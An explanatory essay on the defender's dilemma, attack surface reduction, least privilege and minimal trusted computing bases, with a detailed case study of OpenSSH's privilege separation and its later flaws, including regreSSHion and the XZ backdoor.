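# Attack surface reduction and minimal trusted computing bases as answers to the defender's dilemma

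## The defender's dilemma and the argument for shrinking what must be correct

The defender of a computer system has to get everything right, because an attacker has to succeed only once. Security engineers call this the defender's dilemma, and attack surface reduction and the minimal trusted computing base are two related responses to it. Attack surface reduction removes ways an attacker can reach a system, such as a network service that nobody uses. The trusted computing base is everything whose failure could break the system's security, and keeping it minimal means designing the system so that as little as possible has to be correct.

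A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a rule the system is supposed to enforce. An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to do so. A process is a running program with its own memory, which other processes normally cannot access. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps processes apart. Privilege is the set of actions the system allows a process to take, such as reading every user's files. In the Firefox browser, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), each website runs in a sandbox, a separate process with restricted privileges. An attacker who exploits the code that draws web pages controls only that process, and needs another flaw, in the sandbox, to get further.

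The dilemma has been in textbooks for more than twenty years. O'Reilly's contents list for *Writing Secure Code*, a manual by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc of Microsoft, includes a section called "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma". Its first principle is that the defender must cover all points, while the attacker can choose the weakest. Its second is that the defender can guard only against known attacks, while the attacker can look for unknown flaws. A reviewer of the book, writing for the IEEE in 2003, thought the second principle was a good example of where people end up without a "design basis". The complaint has some merit, because a well-arranged system can withstand an unforeseen attack if the flaw behind it gives access to nothing important.

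In *The worst truism in information security* (2018), Alex Gaynor went further, objecting that the slogan about perfect defenders and lucky attackers sorts systems into the secure and the insecure, so that a single vulnerability anywhere condemns the whole system. That division is too crude for many systems, as the Firefox sandbox shows. Other answers to the dilemma do not require a flawless defense. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), Bejtlich pointed out that a defender who watches for intruders needs to detect only one sign of them to start responding. But detection comes too late if the intruder does the harm on entry, for example by copying a secret key.

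### Why flaws are easier to show than their absence

One working exploit proves that a system has a flaw, but proving that it has none means accounting for every input it could receive and every line of code that could handle those inputs. In the first part of their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement". To show that a system meets it, a designer has to show that no possible threat has been overlooked. Normal use does little to reveal mistakes that allow improper access, because ordinary users don't try to get in that way.

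Testing does not close the gap either. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra (1970) described a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, but testing all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs of inputs would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A convincing demonstration of correctness requires reasoning from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. The case for such reasoning is even stronger when there is an attacker, who deliberately searches for the rare input that ordinary use would almost never hit.

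Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, generalized the asymmetry. A break-in proves that a system does not avoid bad outcomes, but no period without one, however long, proves that the system will avoid them, because a break-in may still happen. Herley had used a password of six lower-case characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not establish that the password was safe.

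Mozilla challenged the usual pessimism about defense in April 2026, after an AI model found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, by arguing that the defects are finite and that defenders can finally find them all. In November, EconoTimes reported that an OpenAI model had found 81 more (*GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The defects in any fixed version of a program are indeed finite, but finding many of them does not show that none remain.

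### A toy calculation

The defender's position worsens quickly as a program grows. Dijkstra noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly pᴺ. Suppose that each thousand lines of code independently has a 1 percent chance of holding an exploitable flaw. A program of 10,000 lines has ten such blocks, so the probability that it has no exploitable flaw is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. For a program of 10 million lines, which has 10,000 blocks, the probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁴.

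| Lines of code | Expected number of flawed blocks | Probability of no exploitable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 1 million | 10 | 0.00004 |
| 10 million | 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

More careful programming can make the large program likely to be flawless only if it cuts the flaw rate enormously. If the rate falls a hundredfold, to 0.01 percent per thousand lines, the probability that 10 million lines contain no flaws is still only 0.37. Reaching 0.90 takes a thousandfold reduction. A designer who can make security depend on only 10,000 of those lines gets the same 0.90 probability for them at the original flaw rate.

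The 1 percent is an invented figure, and both assumptions behind the calculation are wrong in detail. Independence means that a flaw in one block does not change the chance of a flaw in the next. Real flaws probably cluster, because programmers repeat their mistakes and copy bad routines. For a given average rate, clustering leaves more large programs clean than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where either every block has the flaw or none does, a program of any size has a 99 percent chance of being clean.

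The uniformity assumption gives every thousand lines the same risk, whether they decode hostile data from the network or draw a menu. This can make the small program look safer than it is. The code that has to stay in the trusted part may well be the hardest to write, and if each thousand lines of it has a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw, the chance that 10,000 lines are clean drops to 0.35. The calculation also leaves out flaws that arise when two blocks of code are each correct alone but wrong together. It supports only the conclusion that, unless flaws cluster heavily, the chance of a clean program falls exponentially as the program grows.

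Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) models the search for flaws as a race between an attacker, Paddy, and a defender, Brian. It supposes that a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy can do 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year. In a year, Paddy finds about one bug and Brian finds about 10,000, but even with 10,000 times as much testing, Brian has only a 1 percent chance of having found Paddy's bug. Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, which are ten times what his own inputs give and so overstate Brian's chances.

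The outcome depends on how many bugs there are. If the number falls from a million to ten and everything else in Anderson's model stays the same, Paddy, the attacker, needs 100,000 years on average to find his first bug, while Brian, the defender, will probably have found most of the ten within a century. That is still too slow to help Brian, but he is now far ahead of Paddy, and ten bugs are few enough that methods better than random testing might remove them all.

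### The argument in five premises

Anderson considered three ways out of the trap. The first is that perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs affect security, but Paddy could make up for that with 100 volunteers. The second is that a single fix might remove many bugs at once, as when a new compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) rules out a common kind of memory error. The third is to make the security-critical part small enough for its designers to find the bugs in it. A quarter of a century later, Adrian (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Playing whack-a-mole is losing*. Adrian argues that patching flaws one by one as reports come in does not secure a product. Security teams must instead make sure that the bugs cannot happen, for instance by writing code in safer ways, or that they no longer matter because the architecture limits what they can do.

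Shrinking the trusted part is a way of making most bugs not matter. Written out in full, the argument for it has five premises:

1. Containment: only a fault in the trusted part can break the security requirement.
2. Smallness: the trusted part can be small while the system stays useful.
3. Certifiability: someone can show that a part of that size is free of flaws.
4. Foundations: the hardware beneath the trusted part, and whatever else the demonstration takes for granted, behaves as assumed.
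5. Specification: the stated requirement captures the harm that people care about.

If all five hold, the defender has to get only one small part of the system right instead of all of it, which is an achievable task.

Containment makes all code outside the trusted part untrusted, meaning that it cannot break the requirement even if an attacker controls it completely. Containment holds only relative to a particular requirement. If an attacker controls the Firefox process that draws a bank's web page, a working sandbox still stops the attacker from reading the files on the user's disk, but not from showing the user a false account balance. The same page-drawing code is therefore untrusted for keeping the files private and trusted for displaying the correct balance.

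Containment does not guarantee a small trusted part. Any component that could break a security requirement belongs in the trusted part, so each further promise to the user tends to enlarge it. Anderson thought a minimal trusted base was unlikely to arrive soon, even though engineers had understood its value since the early 1970s. It would make applications harder to develop, and the companies that sell operating systems compete for developers.

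On certifiability, *Basic Principles of Information Protection* argues that because normal use does not reveal security flaws, people have to inspect software line by line, which they can do successfully only if the design is small and simple. Smallness helps, but even Dijkstra's multiplier, a single component, could not be tested exhaustively. A small component also needs a structure that a reader can follow or a mathematical proof can cover. Because inspectors also miss things, the strongest claims of certifiability rest on proof.

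A proof holds only if its assumptions do. *SoK: Guarantees in Software Security* (2024) gives examples from formally verified software, which has a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. In one case, a bug survived in a verified function because an axiom in the proof was invalid. In another, Murray and colleagues had proved that the seL4 kernel lets information flow only as its security policy permits, but five years later the Spectre flaw in processors violated that property, even though the kernel's code had not changed. A successful attack at least exposes such faulty assumptions, as Herley observes of errors about what an attacker cannot do.

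Specifications fail differently, because a system can do everything its specification states and still allow harm. The same survey reports a bug in a verified program analysis that verification missed because the specification required too little. Herley distinguishes systems that meet a list of stated goals from systems that avoid bad outcomes. An engineer can check whether a system meets the goals, but people want it to avoid bad outcomes, and an attacker who does something outside the model can cause one even when every goal is met. No amount of work on the trusted part can fix this, because the fault is in the specification.

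The argument may also apply to artificial intelligence. If nobody can show an AI system to be trustworthy, its users have to treat it as untrusted code, but they might be able to limit its outputs so tightly that checking them becomes a finite task. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on Dijkstra's remark, notes an exception for functions with a finite set of inputs, which can be proved correct by trying every input. Something similar might work for outputs. If an AI can only choose one of four actions, a reviewer can examine all four in advance and allow the arrangement only if each would be acceptable whenever the AI might choose it. But a finite set can still be too large to check, as Dijkstra's multiplier showed. A message of 100 characters, drawn from 26 letters and a space, can take about 10¹⁴³ forms. Containment would also require that the AI can affect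 the world only through the reviewed outputs, and specification would require that any output that passes the review is in fact harmless.

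## Trusted computing base, attack surface and least privilege defined

A designer can make a system safer by shrinking the trusted computing base (TCB), the attack surface, or the access that each program has. Under the principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its job needs. Some changes shrink all three, which may be why people tend to confuse them. Other changes shrink only one, and the argument in five premises depends only on the TCB.

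### From the reference monitor to the Orange Book

The idea behind the TCB came from the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. No system on the market could keep their classified data separate, so the Air Force paid for separate machines or cleared every user to the highest level. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, James P. Anderson (1972) reported on behalf of a panel of experts that solving this problem might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems by 20 to 40 percent. The panel was concerned about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run any program on the machine.

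The panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the first program's user may do. The hardware and software that do the checking must be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. Any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyze.

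Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own region of memory. To use a device, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that restriction switched off, so the check did not always happen. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either. It was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too large to analyze completely, and it was not tamper-proof, since testers had broken into it several times.

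In *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, Nibaldi (1979) gave an early definition of the TCB as all the access control mechanisms of an operating system, which together implement Anderson's reference monitor. They include the security kernel, which does the basic checking, and "trusted processes", which need to break the usual rules to provide services such as declassifying a document. Nibaldi advised designers to keep everything else out of the TCB. A proof that the TCB enforces the rules would then cover the whole system, because nothing outside the TCB could break those rules.

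The trusted processes made verification harder. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, gave the example of the program that manages a printer's queue. To stop secrets from leaking downwards, military systems did not let a program write to anything with a lower classification than its own. The printing program had to read files of every classification, so it ran at the highest level. Deleting a file counts as writing to it, so the program could not delete the less secret files after printing them. Designers therefore exempted it from the rule. But an exempt program could leak secrets, so the verifiers had to check it together with the kernel, and they had no theory of what to prove about the combination.

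Rushby's remedy was to design the system as if each part had its own computer, with wires only between the parts that need to communicate. If users with different clearances share only files, only the file server has to be trustworthy, and its task is simple enough to specify. A separation kernel then runs all the parts on one processor, giving each an environment indistinguishable from a private machine. The kernel contains no rules about who may read what, because the file server enforces them.

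Engineers at Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment built a separation kernel that took up only about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. They kept it small partly by leaving out scheduling and by forbidding devices to access memory directly. The TCB of a system built on such a kernel also includes parts like the file server, but verifiers can examine each part separately.

Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, complained that a security kernel performing all the trusted functions tends to become large, complex and unstructured.

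### Trusted and trustworthy

The US Department of Defense (1985) made the TCB the central term of the Orange Book, its standard for evaluating computer systems. The standard graded systems from D, the lowest, to A1. The Department wanted to grade ordinary commercial products as well as those with a security kernel, so it let the TCB be anything from a small kernel to the entire system.

A component is trusted if security depends on it, whether or not it deserves that dependence. A component that does deserve it is trustworthy. GCOS III was trusted, because its users' secrets depended on it, but it was not trustworthy.

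The Orange Book graded systems on their trustworthiness. When a manufacturer added security to a finished product, the TCB usually covered most of the system, and evaluators could judge it only by testing, so these products got the lower grades. The higher grades went to systems designed from the start to be analyzed.

The Department of Defense also recognized that a TCB can enforce the rules only if administrators enter the right settings, such as each user's clearance. It treated these settings as external inputs to the TCB. But wrong settings can break the security requirement, so the settings are part of the TCB too.

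What belongs to the TCB depends on the requirement, as with the code that draws web pages in Firefox. Rushby described a device that sits between a computer and a network and encrypts what the computer sends. One component receives the plain data and passes them to an encryption unit, and another puts the result on the network. The two components must also exchange control information, such as packet headers, over a link that bypasses the encryption unit. The component that handles the plain data is too large and complex to verify, so a small program, the censor, checks that traffic on the bypass looks like a legitimate exchange of control information. The separation kernel ensures that no other link exists.

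If the requirement is to keep unencrypted user data off the network, the TCB consists of the kernel, the censor, the encryption unit and the hardware they run on. The requirement must still allow some leakage, because a hostile component could hide a little data in well-formed headers, and the censor only reduces this leakage to a level the designers accept.

Suppose instead that the requirement is for the device to keep working. The British kernel, designed for such devices, lets each component run until it voluntarily gives up the processor. Any component can therefore stop the whole device by never giving up the processor, so every component is in the TCB for this requirement, although the code is the same.

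### Counting and weighing the ways in

The attack surface is the set of entry points, channels and data through which an attacker can reach a system. To measure it, Michael Howard of Microsoft listed 17 kinds of feature that are likely to be attacked, such as open network connections, guest accounts and files with weak access rules. He used these to calculate a score for each of seven versions of Windows.

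In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing added three more kinds of feature to the score and compared five versions of Windows. They wanted a better measure than the number of known bugs, which leaves out undiscovered bugs and treats a harmless bug like a disastrous one. Counting public security bulletins ignores how the owner has set up the machine. Windows Server 2003, as shipped, scored far lower than its predecessors. Switching on its web server raised the score only slightly, whereas doing the same on Windows NT 4.0 raised it sharply. Howard and colleagues meant the score only for comparing similar systems that face the same threats, and did not claim to have found the right list of features.

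Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing later developed a more systematic measure, which they set out in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011). It covers three kinds of resource. Methods are the routines in the program that receive data from outside or send data out. Channels are the connections an attacker can use, such as a network port, and data items are stored data that both outsiders and the program can use, such as files. Each resource gets a ratio, its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to reach it. A method's damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, and the effort depends on the access rights the attacker must first obtain. The attack surface is then three sums:

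(Σ ratios of methods, Σ ratios of channels, Σ ratios of data items)

Suppose a file server also has a status page that anyone can open in a web browser. A method has a damage potential of 5 if it runs with administrator privilege and 3 if it runs as an ordinary user. The effort an attacker needs to reach something is 1 if it is open to everyone, 3 if it requires a user's account, and 5 if only an administrator has access.

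| Resource | Kind | Damage potential | Effort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in | Method | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Download a file | Method | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Upload a file | Method | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Show the status page | Method | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| File-transfer port | Channel | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Web port | Channel | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Settings file | Data item | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Users' files | Data item | 3 | 3 | 1 |

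With the status page on, the attack surface is (12, 4, 2). Switching the page off removes one method and the web port, which leaves (7, 2, 2). The data items don't change, because the server still uses the same files.

The owner could also keep the page but run it as an ordinary user. Its ratio would drop from 5 to 3, and the total for methods from 12 to 10, although an attacker would have as many ways in as before. Manadhata and Wing's measure therefore depends partly on privilege, unlike a plain count of entry points.

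Neither kind of number reflects how much code lies behind an entry point. The login routine scores 5 whether it has 50 lines or 50,000, but the longer version adds far more to the TCB. The weights are also a matter of judgment. If administrator privilege counted as 10 instead of 5, switching off the page would look like a bigger improvement.

### Least privilege and the case against it

Saltzer and Schroeder gave the principle of least privilege its standard wording in 1975: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For example, a program that displays images does not need to send data over the network, so the operating system should not let it. According to the Orange Book, the purpose of the principle is to limit the damage from accidents, errors and unauthorized use.

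Bernstein (2007), who wrote the mail server qmail, called the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong" in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*. He accepted that minimizing privilege might reduce the damage from some security holes, but objected that it almost never fixes the holes.

His example was the Netscape browser, which used a separate helper program to look up websites' numerical addresses in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. In 1996 Ian Goldberg and colleagues described a way to confine the helper so that it could not reach the user's disk. In 2002 a security advisory reported a bug in the code that such programs used for lookups. An attacker could use the bug to take over even a confined helper, change every address that Netscape received from then on, and so steal the user's web connections. The helper's bugs could therefore still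 violate the user's security requirements after the confinement, and someone still had to fix them.

Bernstein would rather take code out of the TCB. His example is the routine in Sendmail, a rival mail server, that extracts an email address from a message's header. In 2003 Mark Dowd found a flaw in it that let an attacker take over the whole machine by sending a single email. Suppose the routine can read only the one message it is processing and can do nothing except print one address. An attacker who controls it can then choose the address it prints, but whoever wrote the message could do that anyway. The flaw remains, but it no longer matters for security. The DNS helper is harder to restrict this way because it handles data from many sources and must stop each source from altering the others' data.

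The objection is convincing if the aim is a system without holes, but limiting damage is also worth something. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of taking over the DNS helper in a given year, and that stolen files would cost the user $1,000 and diverted connections another $500. Denying the helper access to the disk leaves the 10 percent chance unchanged but cuts the expected annual loss from $150 to $50.

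Confinement can also shrink a TCB if we consider each of the user's requirements separately. Bernstein's test is whether code can violate any of them, so the confined helper remains in the TCB because it can still send the user to the wrong website. But it can no longer read the user's files, so it is outside the TCB for keeping those files private. An attacker who diverts connections can send the browser hostile pages, and a flaw in the browser might then expose the disk, but the browser had to withstand hostile pages anyway.

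Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone will ever remove all the flaws from the trusted code. Bernstein hoped so, and regarded work on minimizing privilege as a distraction from that goal. People who expect flaws to keep turning up have good reason to care about how much damage each one can do.

### Four hard cases

A firewall that closes a port to a running service gives an attacker one fewer way in, but the service keeps all its privileges. It could still do harm if something else made it misbehave, such as a hostile file that arrives by another route. The service leaves the TCB only if the owner stops or confines it.

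Sandboxing can remove an image decoder from the TCB even though the decoder still reads hostile images. Bernstein described a sandbox, made from standard Unix controls, in which the decoder can only read one image and write out the resulting picture. The same kind of controls enforce least privilege, but they achieve more here than they did for the DNS helper because the decoder handles data from a single source. An attacker who takes it over can only spoil a picture that the attacker supplied. This depends on the sandbox working, and Bernstein also assumed that the processor does not leak secrets between processes.

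The operating system can confine a mail reader to keep it away from the user's other files, but this doesn't stop an attacker from using one message to steal or corrupt another. The mail reader's code is still trusted to keep messages apart. To reduce the amount of trusted code, Bernstein suggested processing each message separately and combining the results as late as possible, so that only the code that combines them has to be correct.

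A library that a privileged process loads runs inside that process and gets all of the process's privileges, even if it needs only a few. The library becomes part of the trusted computing base even if it gives attackers no new way in. Howard and colleagues distinguished application extensions, which run in the application's own process, from helper programs, which run in separate ones.

The table lists the TCB for keeping the user's files private, except for the mail reader, where it lists the TCB for keeping messages apart.

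| Change | TCB | Attack surface | Privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firewall closes a port, and the service keeps running | Service stays in it | Smaller | Unchanged |
| An image decoder moves into a sandbox | Smaller | Same entry points, lower weighted score | Smaller |
| A mail reader loses access to the user's other files | Unchanged | Same entry points, lower weighted score | Smaller |
| A privileged process loads a library | Larger | Unchanged, unless an attacker's data can now reach new code | Unchanged for the process, excessive for the library |

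## Privilege separation in OpenSSH

OpenSSH, a free program for logging in to a computer over a network, is the best-known test of the containment premise. Its server has to read data from strangers, and it also needs the powers of root, the Unix account that can do almost anything. Until 2002, a single process read that data with root's powers, so one flaw in the code that read it could give a stranger control of the whole machine. Privilege separation splits the server into a small privileged process, the monitor, and a larger unprivileged one that must go through the monitor for privileged operations. If containment works, an attacker who takes over the larger process gains very little.

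Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, explained why an ordinary sandbox would not be enough. The server needs root privileges throughout a connection, for example to prove its identity, open terminals and start programs as the logged-in user. A sandbox enforces its rules from outside the server, without information about whether anyone has logged in. It therefore has to allow everything the server might do for a logged-in user, and an attacker who takes over the server before login can do all of that too.

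### How the server divides the work

When a client connects, the listening server forks a copy of itself to handle the connection. This copy, the monitor, keeps its root privileges and forks a child that gives them up. The child first restricts its view of the file system to an empty directory in which it cannot create files, then switches to a user ID and a group ID that nothing else uses. It starts reading what the client sends only after both steps.

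The child handles all the network data, including decoding, decryption and decompression. For anything privileged, it sends a request to the monitor over a private channel. The monitor accepts only the requests that make sense at the current stage of the login:

1. At first, the child can request only the numbers it needs to agree on an encryption key with the client, and a signature that proves the server's identity.
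2. Once the connection is encrypted, it can ask only whether a user name is valid.
3. It can then ask the monitor to check a password or another proof of identity.
4. After a successful login, a different list applies, mainly for renewing encryption keys and for opening and closing terminals.

The monitor accepts some requests only once, and it shuts down if the child sends a request that the current stage does not allow. The monitor also decides whether a login has succeeded. According to *Examining OpenSSH Sandboxing and Privilege Separation*, an analysis by the software company JFrog, a corrupted child that treats an unauthenticated user as logged in gains nothing unless the monitor has also approved the login.

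### Three types of request

Most of the child's requests to the monitor are for information. For example, the child cannot read the password database, so it passes the name and password the user typed to the monitor, which replies whether they are correct.

The child must also ask the monitor for signatures. Clients recognize the server by signatures made with its secret host key. An attacker who copied the key could impersonate the server from another machine, even after the administrator had fixed the flaw that exposed it. The monitor therefore never gives the child the key, and before login it signs only once per connection.

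A compromised child process could probably still misuse that one signature by having the monitor sign data from a different connection. But the attacker would have to break in again for each further signature, and could get no more once the administrator had fixed the flaw.

The second type of request is for a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies an object and grants specific rights over it. In Unix the token is a file descriptor, a number that identifies an open file or device in a table the kernel keeps for each process. Creating a terminal requires root, so the monitor creates it, makes the user its owner and passes the descriptor to the child. The child can then use that terminal but still cannot open devices itself.

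The third type, a change of identity, was the hardest to build. After login the child should run with the user's privileges, but Unix has no portable way for an unprivileged process to change its user. The child therefore gives the monitor its encryption keys, message counters and other working data, and exits. The monitor forks a new process, which takes on the user's identity and only then unpacks most of the data, so corrupt data from a hijacked child can damage only the new process. The compression library's data was scattered through memory and harder to move, so Provos and colleagues had the child keep it in memory shared with the monitor.

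They also considered keeping the first child alive to handle encryption and starting a second one for the user's commands. That would have avoided the transfer, but each login would have needed three processes instead of two. The extra process would have added little security, since a logged-in user can normally run any command under that account. It would help mainly where an administrator restricts a user to certain commands.

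### The two-thirds estimate

Provos and colleagues split OpenSSH by changing only about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000. They then counted the lines that run with and without privileges, including those in libraries.

| Code | Unprivileged lines | Privileged lines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH itself | 10,360 | 3,403 |
| OpenSSL, for cryptography | 3,138 | 4,109 |
| zlib, for compression | 4,091 | 0 |
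| S/Key, for one-time passwords | 0 | 879 |
| Total | 17,589 | 8,391 |

On a 1.13 GHz laptop, privilege separation slowed logins and the transfer of a 10-megabyte file by less than 1 percent, which was within the measurement error. The monitor and the child exchange only short messages, so the file never passes between them.

About two thirds of the lines are unprivileged. In what they called a back-of-the-envelope analysis, Provos and colleagues inferred that two thirds of new errors would not give an attacker extra privileges, provided that errors are spread fairly evenly through the code. If each thousand lines has a 1 percent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the invented rate used in the toy calculation, privilege separation lowers the chance that a stranger can become root from about 23 percent to about 8 percent.

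The flaws are probably not spread evenly. Programmers often make memory errors in code that decodes hostile data, as the child does, so the child may contain more than its share of the dangerous flaws. In that case the estimate is too cautious. But the monitor decides who may log in, so a simple logic error there can be enough to admit an attacker, and counting lines gives that error no more weight than any other.

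Provos and colleagues also went through five earlier flaws that had allowed attackers to become root. The split would have contained all of them.

| Flaw | Who could exploit it | What the attacker gets after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic error in code meant to detect an attack on an old version of the protocol | Anyone | The unprivileged child |
| Memory error in zlib | Anyone | The unprivileged child |
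| Error in challenge-response login | Anyone | The unprivileged child |
| Off-by-one error in the code for channels, the separate data streams within a connection | Logged-in users | The privileges the user already has |
| Error in passing on Kerberos tickets, a kind of login credential | Logged-in users | The privileges the user already has |

If each flaw had a 68 percent chance of lying in the unprivileged code, all five would do so about 14 percent of the time. This is only weak evidence that dangerous flaws gather there, because Provos and colleagues chose the examples themselves. The challenge-response flaw is the most convincing case. It became public in June 2002, three months after OpenSSH introduced the split, so nobody could have designed the split around it.

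### What a hijacked child can still do

An error in the child can still cause harm even if it doesn't lead directly to root. Provos and colleagues acknowledged that a hijacked child could open network connections to other services that trust the server's address, slow the machine down by using up its resources, or attack the kernel. They assumed that the kernel's interface was secure and that the cryptography was sound. The TCB therefore includes the kernel, which is far larger than OpenSSH, as well as the 8,391 lines of privileged code.

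Since version 5.9, OpenSSH has reduced some of these dangers by putting the child in a sandbox before login. On Linux, according to JFrog, the sandbox is a list of system calls, which are requests to the kernel. The child can read and write through channels that are already open, but it cannot open files or mark new memory as executable. If it makes a call that the list does not cover, the kernel kills it.

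The sandbox depends on the operating system. Until July 2026, a Linux server that failed to enable the sandbox logged the error and ran without it. Version 10.4 made that failure fatal (OpenSSH, 2026). Three months later, version 10.6 dropped sandboxing on the newest macOS because the system no longer offered the feature the sandbox relied on (OpenSSH, 2026).

In 2023, researchers found a double free in OpenSSH, CVE-2023-25136. A program with this kind of bug releases the same piece of memory twice, which can corrupt its data and sometimes lets an attacker take control. Anyone could trigger this one before logging in, but the faulty code ran in the child. When JFrog's researchers triggered it, the child made a system call that was not on the list, and the kernel killed the child.

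The boundary held, although this was not a severe test. The forbidden call writes output, so the child probably made it to report the memory error, not because an attacker had taken control. Even with full control of the child, an attacker would have needed a second flaw, in the monitor or the kernel, to become root.

### Two ways around the boundary

In July 2024, the security company Qualys reported a much more serious flaw, known as regreSSHion (CVE-2024-6387). The server gives each client a limited time to log in. When that time ran out, the operating system interrupted the server to run a routine that wrote a log entry. On common Linux systems, that routine could start rearranging memory while the interrupted code was halfway through doing the same. An attacker could use the resulting memory corruption to take control of the process.

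Qualys explained that the flaw was in privileged code outside the sandbox, so an unauthenticated attacker could become root (Openwall, 2024). Researchers demonstrated the attack on 32-bit Linux, where it took an average of six to eight hours of continuous connections in the laboratory (OpenSSH, 2024). OpenSSH believed the attack was also possible on 64-bit systems, but nobody had demonstrated it.

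The attacker bypassed the boundary because the flaw was on the privileged side. This is consistent with the two-thirds estimate, which places a third of errors there. But it counts against the hope that people will find the errors in a small trusted part by reading it closely. OpenSSH's developers had fixed the same flaw in 2006. In version 8.5p1, released in 2021, they accidentally removed the line that made the routine safe, and the mistake remained for more than three years in the code that most deserved attention.

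The XZ backdoor got onto the privileged side in a different way. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found hostile code hidden in XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools. The attacker had spent years gaining trust within the project and had become one of its maintainers.

OpenSSH itself did not use XZ, but some Linux distributions had modified the server to tell systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, when it was ready. The modification used a systemd library that loaded the XZ library, so the hostile code was inside the server, with root privileges, before the server had created any child process. Whoever held a particular secret key could run commands as root without logging in. Freund found the backdoor before it had reached most stable Linux releases.

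This attacker also bypassed the boundary. Provos and colleagues counted zlib as unprivileged because only the child uses it on untrusted data, but forking copies the whole program, so zlib's code was in the monitor's memory too. An accidental error in that copy, such as the zlib flaw of 2002, does no damage if the monitor never runs the faulty lines on hostile data. A malicious library, however, can act as soon as a privileged process loads it. The original split therefore took 17,589 lines out of the TCB if the threat is accidental errors, but almost none if a supplier is malicious.

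### Separate programs

OpenSSH has since moved towards keeping unprivileged code out of privileged processes altogether. In May 2024, OpenSSH developer Damien Miller announced in *Splitting sshd* (Miller, 2024) that he had begun dividing the server, sshd, into separate programs. His eventual aim was to put all privileged code in a different program from all unprivileged code.

OpenSSH 9.8, which also fixed regreSSHion, made the first split. A small listener now waits for connections, loads the host keys and limits how many unauthenticated connections can be open at once. It starts a separate program, sshd-session, for each connection. The listener no longer needs any SSH protocol code. OpenSSH also removed the last way to turn off privilege separation and added its own code for notifying systemd, so distributions no longer need the systemd library for this.

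In version 10.0, OpenSSH (2025) moved the code that handles logins into a third program, sshd-auth. A forked child has the same code as its parent at the same addresses, so what an attacker learns about one can help in attacking the other. The child also inherits the parent's data and has to erase any secrets in it. Starting sshd-auth as a separate program avoids both problems. The server also unloads sshd-auth after the login, so a logged-in user can no longer attack its code.

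OpenSSH had not yet achieved Miller's aim in 2026. According to the notes for version 10.5 (OpenSSH, 2026), the sshd-session program can still act as the monitor after login, and it also runs as the unprivileged process that serves the user.

Each split also adds data that the programs must pass to one another, and a hijacked program could try to corrupt that data. The code that connects the programs can also have bugs. OpenSSH 10.4 tightened the checks on the data and changed how the programs share their settings. That change broke the names of some settings, a minor bug that the developers fixed a month later.

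### The flaws of 2025 and 2026

By the summer of 2026, OpenSSH was receiving many security reports, often from AI models or people using them. The project welcomed them, although many of the flaws turned out not to matter in practice. The searches also tested the boundary between the child and the monitor harder than before. The release notes for versions 10.0, 10.4, 10.5 and 10.6 list many security fixes, but none for a flaw that let a hijacked child take over the monitor.

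Several of the server's flaws let logged-in users do things the administrator had meant to forbid. One leaked data within a session.

| Release | Flaw | What happened to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH 10.0, April 2025 | A setting meant to disable all forwarding of connections left two kinds available | Bypassed: the server applied the wrong rule |
| OpenSSH 10.4, July 2026 | The built-in file-transfer server ignored any options after the ninth, including security options | Bypassed: part of the rule was missing |
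| OpenSSH 10.5, August 2026 | A keyword meant to restrict what a key's owner could do did not cover network tunnels | Bypassed: the server applied the wrong rule |
| OpenSSH 10.6, October 2026 | Compression let an attacker who could feed data into one channel recover secrets from another | Bypassed: both channels belonged to the same session |

A Red Hat advisory, reproduced in Mondoo's *RHSA 2026:19069* (2026), lists five more flaws. In one, OpenSSH mishandled the rules on which names in a certificate allow its holder to log in to an account. This was also an authorization error, which separating processes cannot correct.

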